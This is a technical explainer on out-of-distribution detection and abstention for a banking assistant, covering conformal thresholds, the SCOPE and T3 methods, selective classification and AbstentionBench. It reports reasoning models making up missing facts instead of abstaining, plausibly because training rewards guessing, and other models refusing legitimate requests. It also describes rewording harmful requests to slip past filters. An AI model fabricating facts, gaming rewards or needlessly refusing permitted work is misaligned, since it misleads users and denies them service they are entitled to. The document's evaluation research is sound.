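*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold $\tau$ from $M$ supported requests that played no part in training. For a chosen false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, it guarantees that a new supported request $x$ satisfies

$$P(S(x)>\tau)\le\varepsilon+\frac{1}{M+1}$$

In practice this is almost the same as ranking 1,000 held-out messages by unfamiliarity and setting the cutoff to reject the top 50. The theory also proves a limit on false alarms, whatever the shape of the score distribution. If a new supported message comes from the same source as the 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking. At most 51 of those places lead to rejection, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5.1%.

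The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning every ordering of the calibration messages and the new one is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption, so a conformal threshold can go out of date like any other threshold. The guarantee also holds only on average across all supported messages, so the detector could still reject some intents much more often than others. It does not cover how many unsupported requests the detector will catch.

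In five tests with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%. The 8.6% rate is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over possible calibration samples, not to each one.

#### What makes it sequential

The last part of SCOPE examines the stream of decisions to check whether the detector is rejecting more than its usual share. It keeps a running total of evidence:

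$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{p_1}{\bar\varepsilon}\right)^{R_i}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-\bar\varepsilon}\right)^{1-R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if the detector rejects message $i$ and 0 if it accepts it, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the bound from the previous formula. The developer fixes $p_1$ in advance as a guess at the rejection rate in an unfamiliar stream. Li and colleagues set it to 0.30. With $\bar\varepsilon$ at about 0.05, each rejection multiplies the evidence by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.74. After 20 messages, the evidence is about 650 with six rejections and about 80 with five.

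SCOPE declares a change when the evidence reaches 100. If the true rejection rate never exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, the chance that SCOPE ever declares a change is at most 1%, however often an operator checks. This guarantee makes SCOPE less sensitive to small changes. With these settings, the evidence tends to grow only if the detector rejects more than about 15% of messages, so SCOPE would probably miss a rise from 5% to 8%. A smaller $p_1$ would make such a rise easier to detect.

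#### What it caught

The 2026 SCOPE study uses seven language models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table compares the linear probe with Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. "Rejected" is the share of incoming messages that each method rejects at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms.

| Supported | Incoming | Probe, AUROC | Probe, rejected | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, rejected |
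|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Translation dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 75% | 40% | 84% | 0% |
| CLINC150 travel intents | CLINC150 banking intents | 98% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | The other 39 | 45% | 4% | 70% | 18% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | Paraphrased supported requests | 60% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Film-review sentences | More of the same | 50% | 6% | 50% | 5% |

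In the second row, Mahalanobis distance ranked the messages better than the probe did, yet it rejected none of them.

On Banking77, the probe rejected only 4% of requests with unsupported intents, about the same share of supported requests that it was calibrated to reject. Mahalanobis distance rejected 18% of the unsupported requests, but it also rejected every paraphrase of a supported request. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, wrote the paraphrases, and its style was evidently easier to detect than a change of intent. A bank that used Mahalanobis distance would therefore reject a customer's request to freeze a card if the customer had polished it with an AI tool.

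A separate comparison on Llama 2 7B produced very different results, with an AUROC on Banking77 of 95.8% for the linear probe and 67.1% for Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. In one test but not the other, the probe may have trained on examples of the same intents it had to detect. In both tests, it also had some unsupported examples to learn from, while Mahalanobis distance had none, so the probe's lead is partly due to extra information.

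The method's clearest advantage is its speed. On one graphics processor, it added 0.2 milliseconds to the 9.6 milliseconds needed to process a message, and the system can reject the message before generating any text.

### Whether unusual requests are harmful ones

Some developers want to block harmful requests to an assistant instead of off-topic ones. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful requests, so they can miss new kinds. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns only from safe prompts and flags prompts unlike them.

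The T3 method turns each prompt into embeddings with three small models released between 2023 and 2025. It then measures the prompt's position relative to its neighbours, for example whether it falls inside the region that safe prompts occupy. Finally, it fits a model of normal prompts to these measurements for about 40,000 harmless instructions.

This works only to the extent that the unusual requests are also the harmful ones. The soup question is unusual for a bank but harmless. "Please add me to my mother's account so I can pay her bills" is an ordinary request, but a thief might word it just as an honest customer would.

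Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on a model have to be atypical because they exploit weaknesses that natural language doesn't trigger. Their results support this for some kinds of harm. They measure the false-alarm rate on safe prompts when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, which swaps the usual roles in FPR95. On two collections of offensive posts, OffensEval and Davidson, T3's rates were 2.0% and 3.5%, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for what they call the best existing filter. But Perspective API, a commercial filter in the same tests, had rates of 51.7% and 10.7%, so T3's lead on Davidson is much smaller than that comparison suggests. On a third collection, Civil Comments, Perspective API did better than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

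T3 may also have separated the texts by source rather than by harm, since the offensive texts are social-media posts and comments and the safe ones are instructions to an assistant. Scoring the inoffensive posts from the same collections would show how much the source affects the results.

T3 did much worse where harmful and harmless prompts have a similar form. On XSTest, which tests whether models can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones that resemble them, its two versions had AUROCs of 68% and 58%. On pairs of assistant replies in which people had preferred one to the other, T3 and every other method were close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contain a lot of offensive language.

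One proposed counterexample is an attack that rewords harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions. T3 separated these from safe prompts with an AUROC of 98%. This is encouraging, but a single method of rewording may produce a recognisable style, as the paraphrases did in the SCOPE tests. Genuine study questions on the same subjects would make a fairer comparison than general instructions.

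Checking whether a request is unusual works better for detecting off-topic requests than harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues used maths problems as the safe set and philosophy, literature or cooking as the unfamiliar input, and nearly every method they tried told them apart almost perfectly. For harder cases, they suggest using T3 to catch clear outliers and a reasoning model to judge requests near the boundary. In the case of the mother's account, a bank would also need evidence from outside the message, such as an identity check and the mother's consent.

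## From detecting unfamiliar input to abstaining

When an OOD detector flags a message as unfamiliar, the bank still has to decide whether its assistant should act on the message or *abstain* (decline to answer or act). The detector's output isn't enough to decide this, because classifiers get some unfamiliar messages right and some familiar ones wrong.

### Four cases

| | Classifier picks the right intent | Classifier picks the wrong intent |
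|---|---|---|
| Familiar message | "Freeze my account", labelled a freeze request | "How much would I have left after sending Mum £50", labelled a transfer |
| Unfamiliar message | The formal letter about suspending an account, labelled a freeze request | "Can I freeze leftover soup", labelled a freeze request |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the bottom row, and a perfect error predictor would flag the right-hand column. Both would accept the plain freeze request and flag the soup question, but one would also flag the letter and the other the question about Mum.

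The number of messages in each cell depends on the kind of shift. An out-of-scope request has no correct intent, so it can only be in the right-hand column. With background shift, most unfamiliar inputs may be in the left-hand column, as they were for the film-review classifier that stayed accurate on reviews of businesses.

AUROC and FPR95, the usual measures of OOD detection, don't take into account whether the classifier is right. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that OOD detectors tend to reject the familiar inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Both measures count those rejections as mistakes, although flagging the question about Mum would have prevented a wrong transfer.

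### The reject option

Suppose a wrong action costs the bank 10, a fallback reply costs 1 and a correct action costs nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the chosen intent is right, acting costs $10(1-p)$ on average, so the assistant should act only if

$$10(1-p)<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.9$$

At 95%, acting costs 0.5 on average, half as much as the fallback. At 80% it costs 2, which is twice as much.

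The *reject option* lets a classifier withhold an answer. In 1957, C. K. Chow analysed it for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors are relative to rejections. A detector that thresholds maximum softmax probability (MSP) does the same computation, but Chow's purpose was to avoid errors on familiar inputs.

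A detector removes only part of the cost of wrong decisions. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 messages were unfamiliar. If all 500 are out-of-scope and the classifier mislabels 4% of supported requests, then without a detector the bank makes 880 wrong decisions, which cost 8,800. The detector reduces the cost to about 5,700: 850 for its flags, 1,250 for the out-of-scope messages it misses, and about 3,600 for mislabeled supported requests. Most of the remaining cost therefore comes from supported requests, which even an ideal OOD detector would accept.

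#### Coverage and error

Few companies know exactly how much a wrong answer costs them. *Selective prediction* lets them examine the trade-off between answering more inputs and having a lower error rate without specifying that cost. The system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers.

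Take ten messages in order of confidence, where the classifier gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong:

| Messages answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Risk usually rises with coverage, though it can fall, as it does here between six and eight messages. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which researchers often summarise by the area under it.

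The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a system that acts only on scores above 0.9 would then never act. The cost rule therefore needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the predictions with a score of 0.9 should be correct.

### Putting confidence and familiarity in one rule

A classifier's probability is conditional on the message having one of the known intents. Suppose the classifier is 97% sure that a message is a freeze request, and a separate detector puts the chance that the message is in scope at 85%. Since any action on an out-of-scope message is wrong, the chance of being right is

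$$0.85\times0.97\approx0.82$$

Acting would lead to a loss of about 1.75 on average, so the assistant should abstain. A developer who looked only at the 97% would have expected a loss of 0.3.

Separate thresholds don't solve this. If the bank required at least 0.9 on each signal, it would act on a message that scored 0.92 on both, which has only a 0.85 chance of being classified correctly. Raising both thresholds to 0.95 would prevent that, but it would also reject a message that scored 0.99 and 0.93, which has a 0.92 chance of being classified correctly.

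The classifier's probability can also be badly misleading. Suppose a message has a 30% chance of being a freeze request, a 1% chance of being a transfer and a 69% chance of being unsupported. Because softmax covers only the two known intents, it gives the freeze request a probability of 97%, more than three times the true value. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that when unsupported inputs form one extra class, the best detector rejects an input if its top softmax probability is too high relative to the true probability of that class. They also describe a case in which all known classes are equally likely for any given input. The top softmax probability is then the same for every input, however likely each one is to be unsupported.

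Their optimal rule rejects an input when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_y p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, both scaled to include how common each kind of input is. Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero gives Chow's rule. Setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}$ to one removes the classifier's confidence and leaves pure OOD detection.

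With the bank's costs, and the odds of being out of scope in place of the density ratio, the rule gives the same decision as before:

$$10\times0.03+9\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx1.9>1$$

The 9 is the extra cost of acting on an unsupported message, which is 10 instead of the 1 for a fallback.

#### Estimating the unknown part

Because $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, Narasimhan and colleagues propose *plug-in* rules, which use estimates in its place. The simpler version combines any existing confidence score with any existing OOD score and needs only familiar data. They prove that its excess expected loss over the best possible rule is bounded by the errors in the two estimates. The rule may therefore be far from optimal if the estimates are poor, for example when the OOD score is a raw Mahalanobis distance, which is not a density ratio.

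The other version uses unlabelled inputs collected while the system runs, together with a small set known to be familiar. A model estimates how common each input is in live traffic relative to the training data. Suppose this ratio averages 0.9 for the messages known to be familiar, which suggests that about 90% of live traffic is familiar. For a new message with a ratio of 1.5, familiar traffic accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5, so the message has a 40% chance of being unfamiliar. This version is attractive for a bank, which has plenty of unlabelled messages, but drift would make the estimate out of date.

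The tests used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and measured a version of the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better). When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the simpler rule combined with one OOD score got 0.223, against 0.318 for MSP. But on a larger set of familiar images, ImageNet, the same combination did worse than MSP on all eight unfamiliar sets. With another OOD score, the rule did better than every other method on five of the eight and worse than MSP on the other three. The right formula evidently can't make up for a poor OOD score, and a bank would have to test the combination on its own messages before preferring it to plain MSP.

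### Answering questions from unfamiliar sources

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) provides the clearest comparison for text between detecting unfamiliar input and predicting errors. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers each question by selecting words from the passage. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which covered news, trivia and web searches. All the questions had answers.

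The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right. On the other datasets its accuracy ranged from 18% to 48%, with an average of 39%. The average test therefore had these numbers of questions in the four cases:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 3,238 | 762 |
| Another dataset | 1,556 | 2,444 |

Rejecting every unfamiliar question would throw away 1,556 right answers and keep 762 wrong ones.

Kamath and colleagues trained a *calibrator*, a small model that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct. Its inputs are the five highest answer probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, which was different from the unfamiliar one used in the test. They also trained an outlier detector on the same inputs and examples, but to predict whether a question came from SQuAD.

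The table gives the share of questions that each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
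| Best possible with this BERT model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Poor detection only partly explains the outlier detector's low score. A perfect detector that identified every question's source, but had no other information, could answer all the SQuAD questions and a few of the others before accuracy fell below 80%. Its coverage would be about 51%, still less than the calibrator's. It could never reach 90% accuracy, because it cannot distinguish hard SQuAD questions from easy ones.

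BERT's own probability did poorly in the mixture because the same value corresponded to different accuracies on different sources. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so a single threshold for both groups accepted too many unfamiliar questions. When the test contained questions from only one group, the calibrator had almost no advantage.

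Some of the calibrator's gain may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. Passage length differs greatly between datasets, and without it as a feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. The figures may also understate the calibrator's performance. In one pairing of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of its most confident errors and found that 62% were acceptable answers that the scoring had marked wrong.

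An overall accuracy target of 80% also doesn't show which users get the wrong answers. At that setting, the calibrator's answers were 89% accurate on SQuAD questions and 60% accurate on unfamiliar ones. A bank that opened its chat to business customers could meet its overall target while giving those customers far worse service, so it should measure risk separately for each group.

### Withholding summaries and translations

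A system that writes text can also abstain by withholding an output that is likely to be poor. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) call this *selective generation* in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They tested a summariser trained on BBC articles by asking people to rate its summaries from 1 to 5. It summarised 100 texts from each of four sources: the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit stories, and chat dialogues.

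Perplexity, computed here on the model's output, was a moderate guide to the quality of summaries of BBC articles, with a rank correlation of 0.256. Ignoring ties, it put about 63% of pairs of summaries in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries of chat dialogues, the correlation fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs.

Their OOD score is a relative Mahalanobis distance. It is the distance from the summary's embedding to those of the training summaries, minus the distance to those of summaries that the model wrote for general web text. They combined this score with perplexity by ranking every summary on each measure and adding the two percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, and the system withholds the summaries with the highest totals first.

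| Score | Correlation with quality, BBC only | Correlation with quality, all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost useless for finding bad summaries among BBC articles, but it beat perplexity across all four sources because it identified the sources that the summariser handled badly. Combining the two measures kept most of the advantages of each and gave the highest average quality at almost every rate of abstention.

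In translation, the OOD score was less useful, beating perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of its translations. None of the OOD scores could reliably detect one unfamiliar source, a collection of legal texts that shares much of its vocabulary with the training data. This would not have hurt a developer who wanted good translations, because the model translated the legal texts well, and the combined score also kept them until nearly all translations had been withheld.

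### Unfamiliar, unanswerable, underspecified and out-of-scope

People use "a question the system can't answer" to describe several problems, each of which calls for a different check and a different reply. A message can have more than one of these problems.

| Problem | Example | What would reveal it | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | The formal letter about suspending an account | A comparison with the training messages | Freeze the account, if the classifier is reliable on such letters |
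| Unanswerable | "What will interest rates be in 2040?" | Knowledge that no one has the answer | Explain that nobody knows |
| Underspecified | "Send £50 to Sam", from a customer with two payees called Sam | The customer's list of payees | Ask which Sam |
| Out-of-scope | "Can I freeze leftover soup" | The list of supported requests | Say what the assistant can do |

The request to pay Sam is the hardest for the methods in the earlier sections. It resembles hundreds of training messages, and the classifier correctly labels it a transfer, so both the OOD score and the confidence will be high. The problem appears only when the system looks for the payee.

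Kamath and colleagues tested whether the ability to abstain on questions from unfamiliar sources carries over to recognizing unanswerable questions, and vice versa. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that resemble the original ones but that the passage doesn't answer. When they used the calibrator's confidence to identify these questions, the system scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% from always giving the most common response. Training BERT on the unanswerable questions hardly improved abstention on unfamiliar sources.

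### Abstention by large language models

Large language models can express doubt in words, without any threshold. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured how often they do so when they should. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch needless abstention. It covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
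- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. A model passes if it says it doesn't know, adds a suitable caveat, points out what is missing or asks for clarification. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time.

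The 20 models dated from 2024 and early 2025. They did well on questions with no known answer but had trouble in the other five situations. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, they almost never abstained. Size made hardly any difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as good at abstaining as the version with 8 billion. Precision was generally high, meaning that the models were usually right when they abstained.

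#### The effect of reasoning training

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, where it improved accuracy. The models often made up information missing from a question and then used it to solve the problem.

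The researchers cut the reasoning short after about 4,000 tokens and made the models give a final answer, which might have discouraged abstention. But when they varied the limit for s1.1 between 512 and 4,096 tokens, raising it never improved abstention and made it worse on one maths dataset. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

They suspect that the reward used in training causes the problem. This is plausible because, if training gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns more on average than abstaining, so under the cost rule the best threshold is zero instead of 0.9. In Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded checkable answers, which fits this explanation.

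Few results exist for newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. The full model and its two smaller versions abstained at similar rates, and more reasoning effort made abstention rarer. The pattern from AbstentionBench seems to have persisted into 2026, at least for that family of models. However, instructions to a robot differ considerably from questions to a bank. The pattern may also depend on how developers train the models, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention after changing what the training rewards.

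#### Whether models know what they don't know

There is decent evidence that language models contain usable information about when they don't know an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models, with the right prompt, gave probabilities of being correct that became better calibrated as the models grew. In their own tests, models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain also increased abstention without much loss of precision, which would be hard to explain if the models couldn't distinguish at all between questions they should answer and questions they shouldn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further, concluding that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

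The evidence against the phrase is that the information often doesn't affect the reply. Doubts in a reasoning trace that nobody reads don't help a customer who gets a confident wrong answer. Those doubts are also a noisy signal. Precision fell when the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, particularly for s1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. It evidently expressed doubt about many questions it could answer. An internal signal might also reflect something simpler than solvability, such as length. Deleting the context from a maths problem makes it much shorter, so a signal based on length would separate many of the altered problems from the originals.

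The phrase is therefore defensible, for some kinds of question, as a claim about what a model's internal states contain, but it describes the model's behavior poorly. It also has no bearing on whether a question is in scope. A large model can probably answer correctly whether soup freezes, but the bank still wants it to decline the question.

### Fallbacks, clarifying questions and handovers

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* lists three things a system can do with an unfamiliar input: abstain, ask a person for feedback, or gather more information. For a bank, these correspond roughly to a fallback reply, a handover to staff, and a clarifying question.

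A clarifying question can be the cheapest of the three when the classifier has a good guess. Suppose asking "Do you want to freeze your account?" costs the bank 0.5 in delay and annoyance. If the customer says yes, the assistant acts correctly, and if the customer says no, it gives the fallback reply at a further cost of 1. The average cost is

$$0.5+(1-p)$$

For the message with an 82% chance of being a freeze request, that comes to about 0.68, compared with 1 for an immediate fallback and 1.75 for acting. With these values, the assistant should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.94. Below 0.5 the guess is too likely to be wrong to be worth asking about, and above 0.94 the question wastes the customer's time. The calculation assumes that customers read the question properly, but some will press "yes" just to move on.

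A handover uses staff time, so it makes most sense when a fallback would leave the customer with a serious problem. For example, someone who reports a payment they don't recognise needs more than a list of things the assistant can do. Handover also suits the question about Mum's account from the previous section, since staff can check identity and consent. However, a handover may be little better than a fallback if the queue is two hours long.

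The harm from abstaining also varies by intent. Suppose we assign a loss of 2 to a needless freeze, which the customer can quickly undo, a loss of 10 to leaving a stolen card active, and no loss to abstaining when no freeze is needed. If $p$ is the probability that a freeze is needed, the assistant should freeze the card when $2(1-p)<10p$, or when $p$ is above about 0.17. A threshold of 0.9 for every intent would leave many stolen cards active.

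#### Abstaining too often

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions with images and compares their accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that does well only on the answerable questions abstains too little, while a model with the reverse pattern abstains too much. Excessive abstention can come from a checking step that overrules correct answers, which is a risk for any bank that adds a second model to review the first. AbstentionBench found too little abstention far more often than too much, but assistants with a narrow scope can refuse many legitimate requests, as some did in the off-topic tests.

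Needless abstention also won't affect all customers equally. If a detector flags 5% of supported requests overall, it might flag 3% of those from people who write like the training examples and 23% of those from the 10% of customers who write in a second language or in formal prose. This second group would have to repeat themselves far more often to get the same service. Narasimhan and colleagues leave the effect of their rules on rare subgroups for future work.

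None of these studies measures how a fallback, a clarifying question or a handover affects customers in practice. A bank could estimate these effects by randomly choosing one of the three responses for each message in a borderline sample, then recording how many customers complete their request, how long it takes and how many have to contact the bank again.
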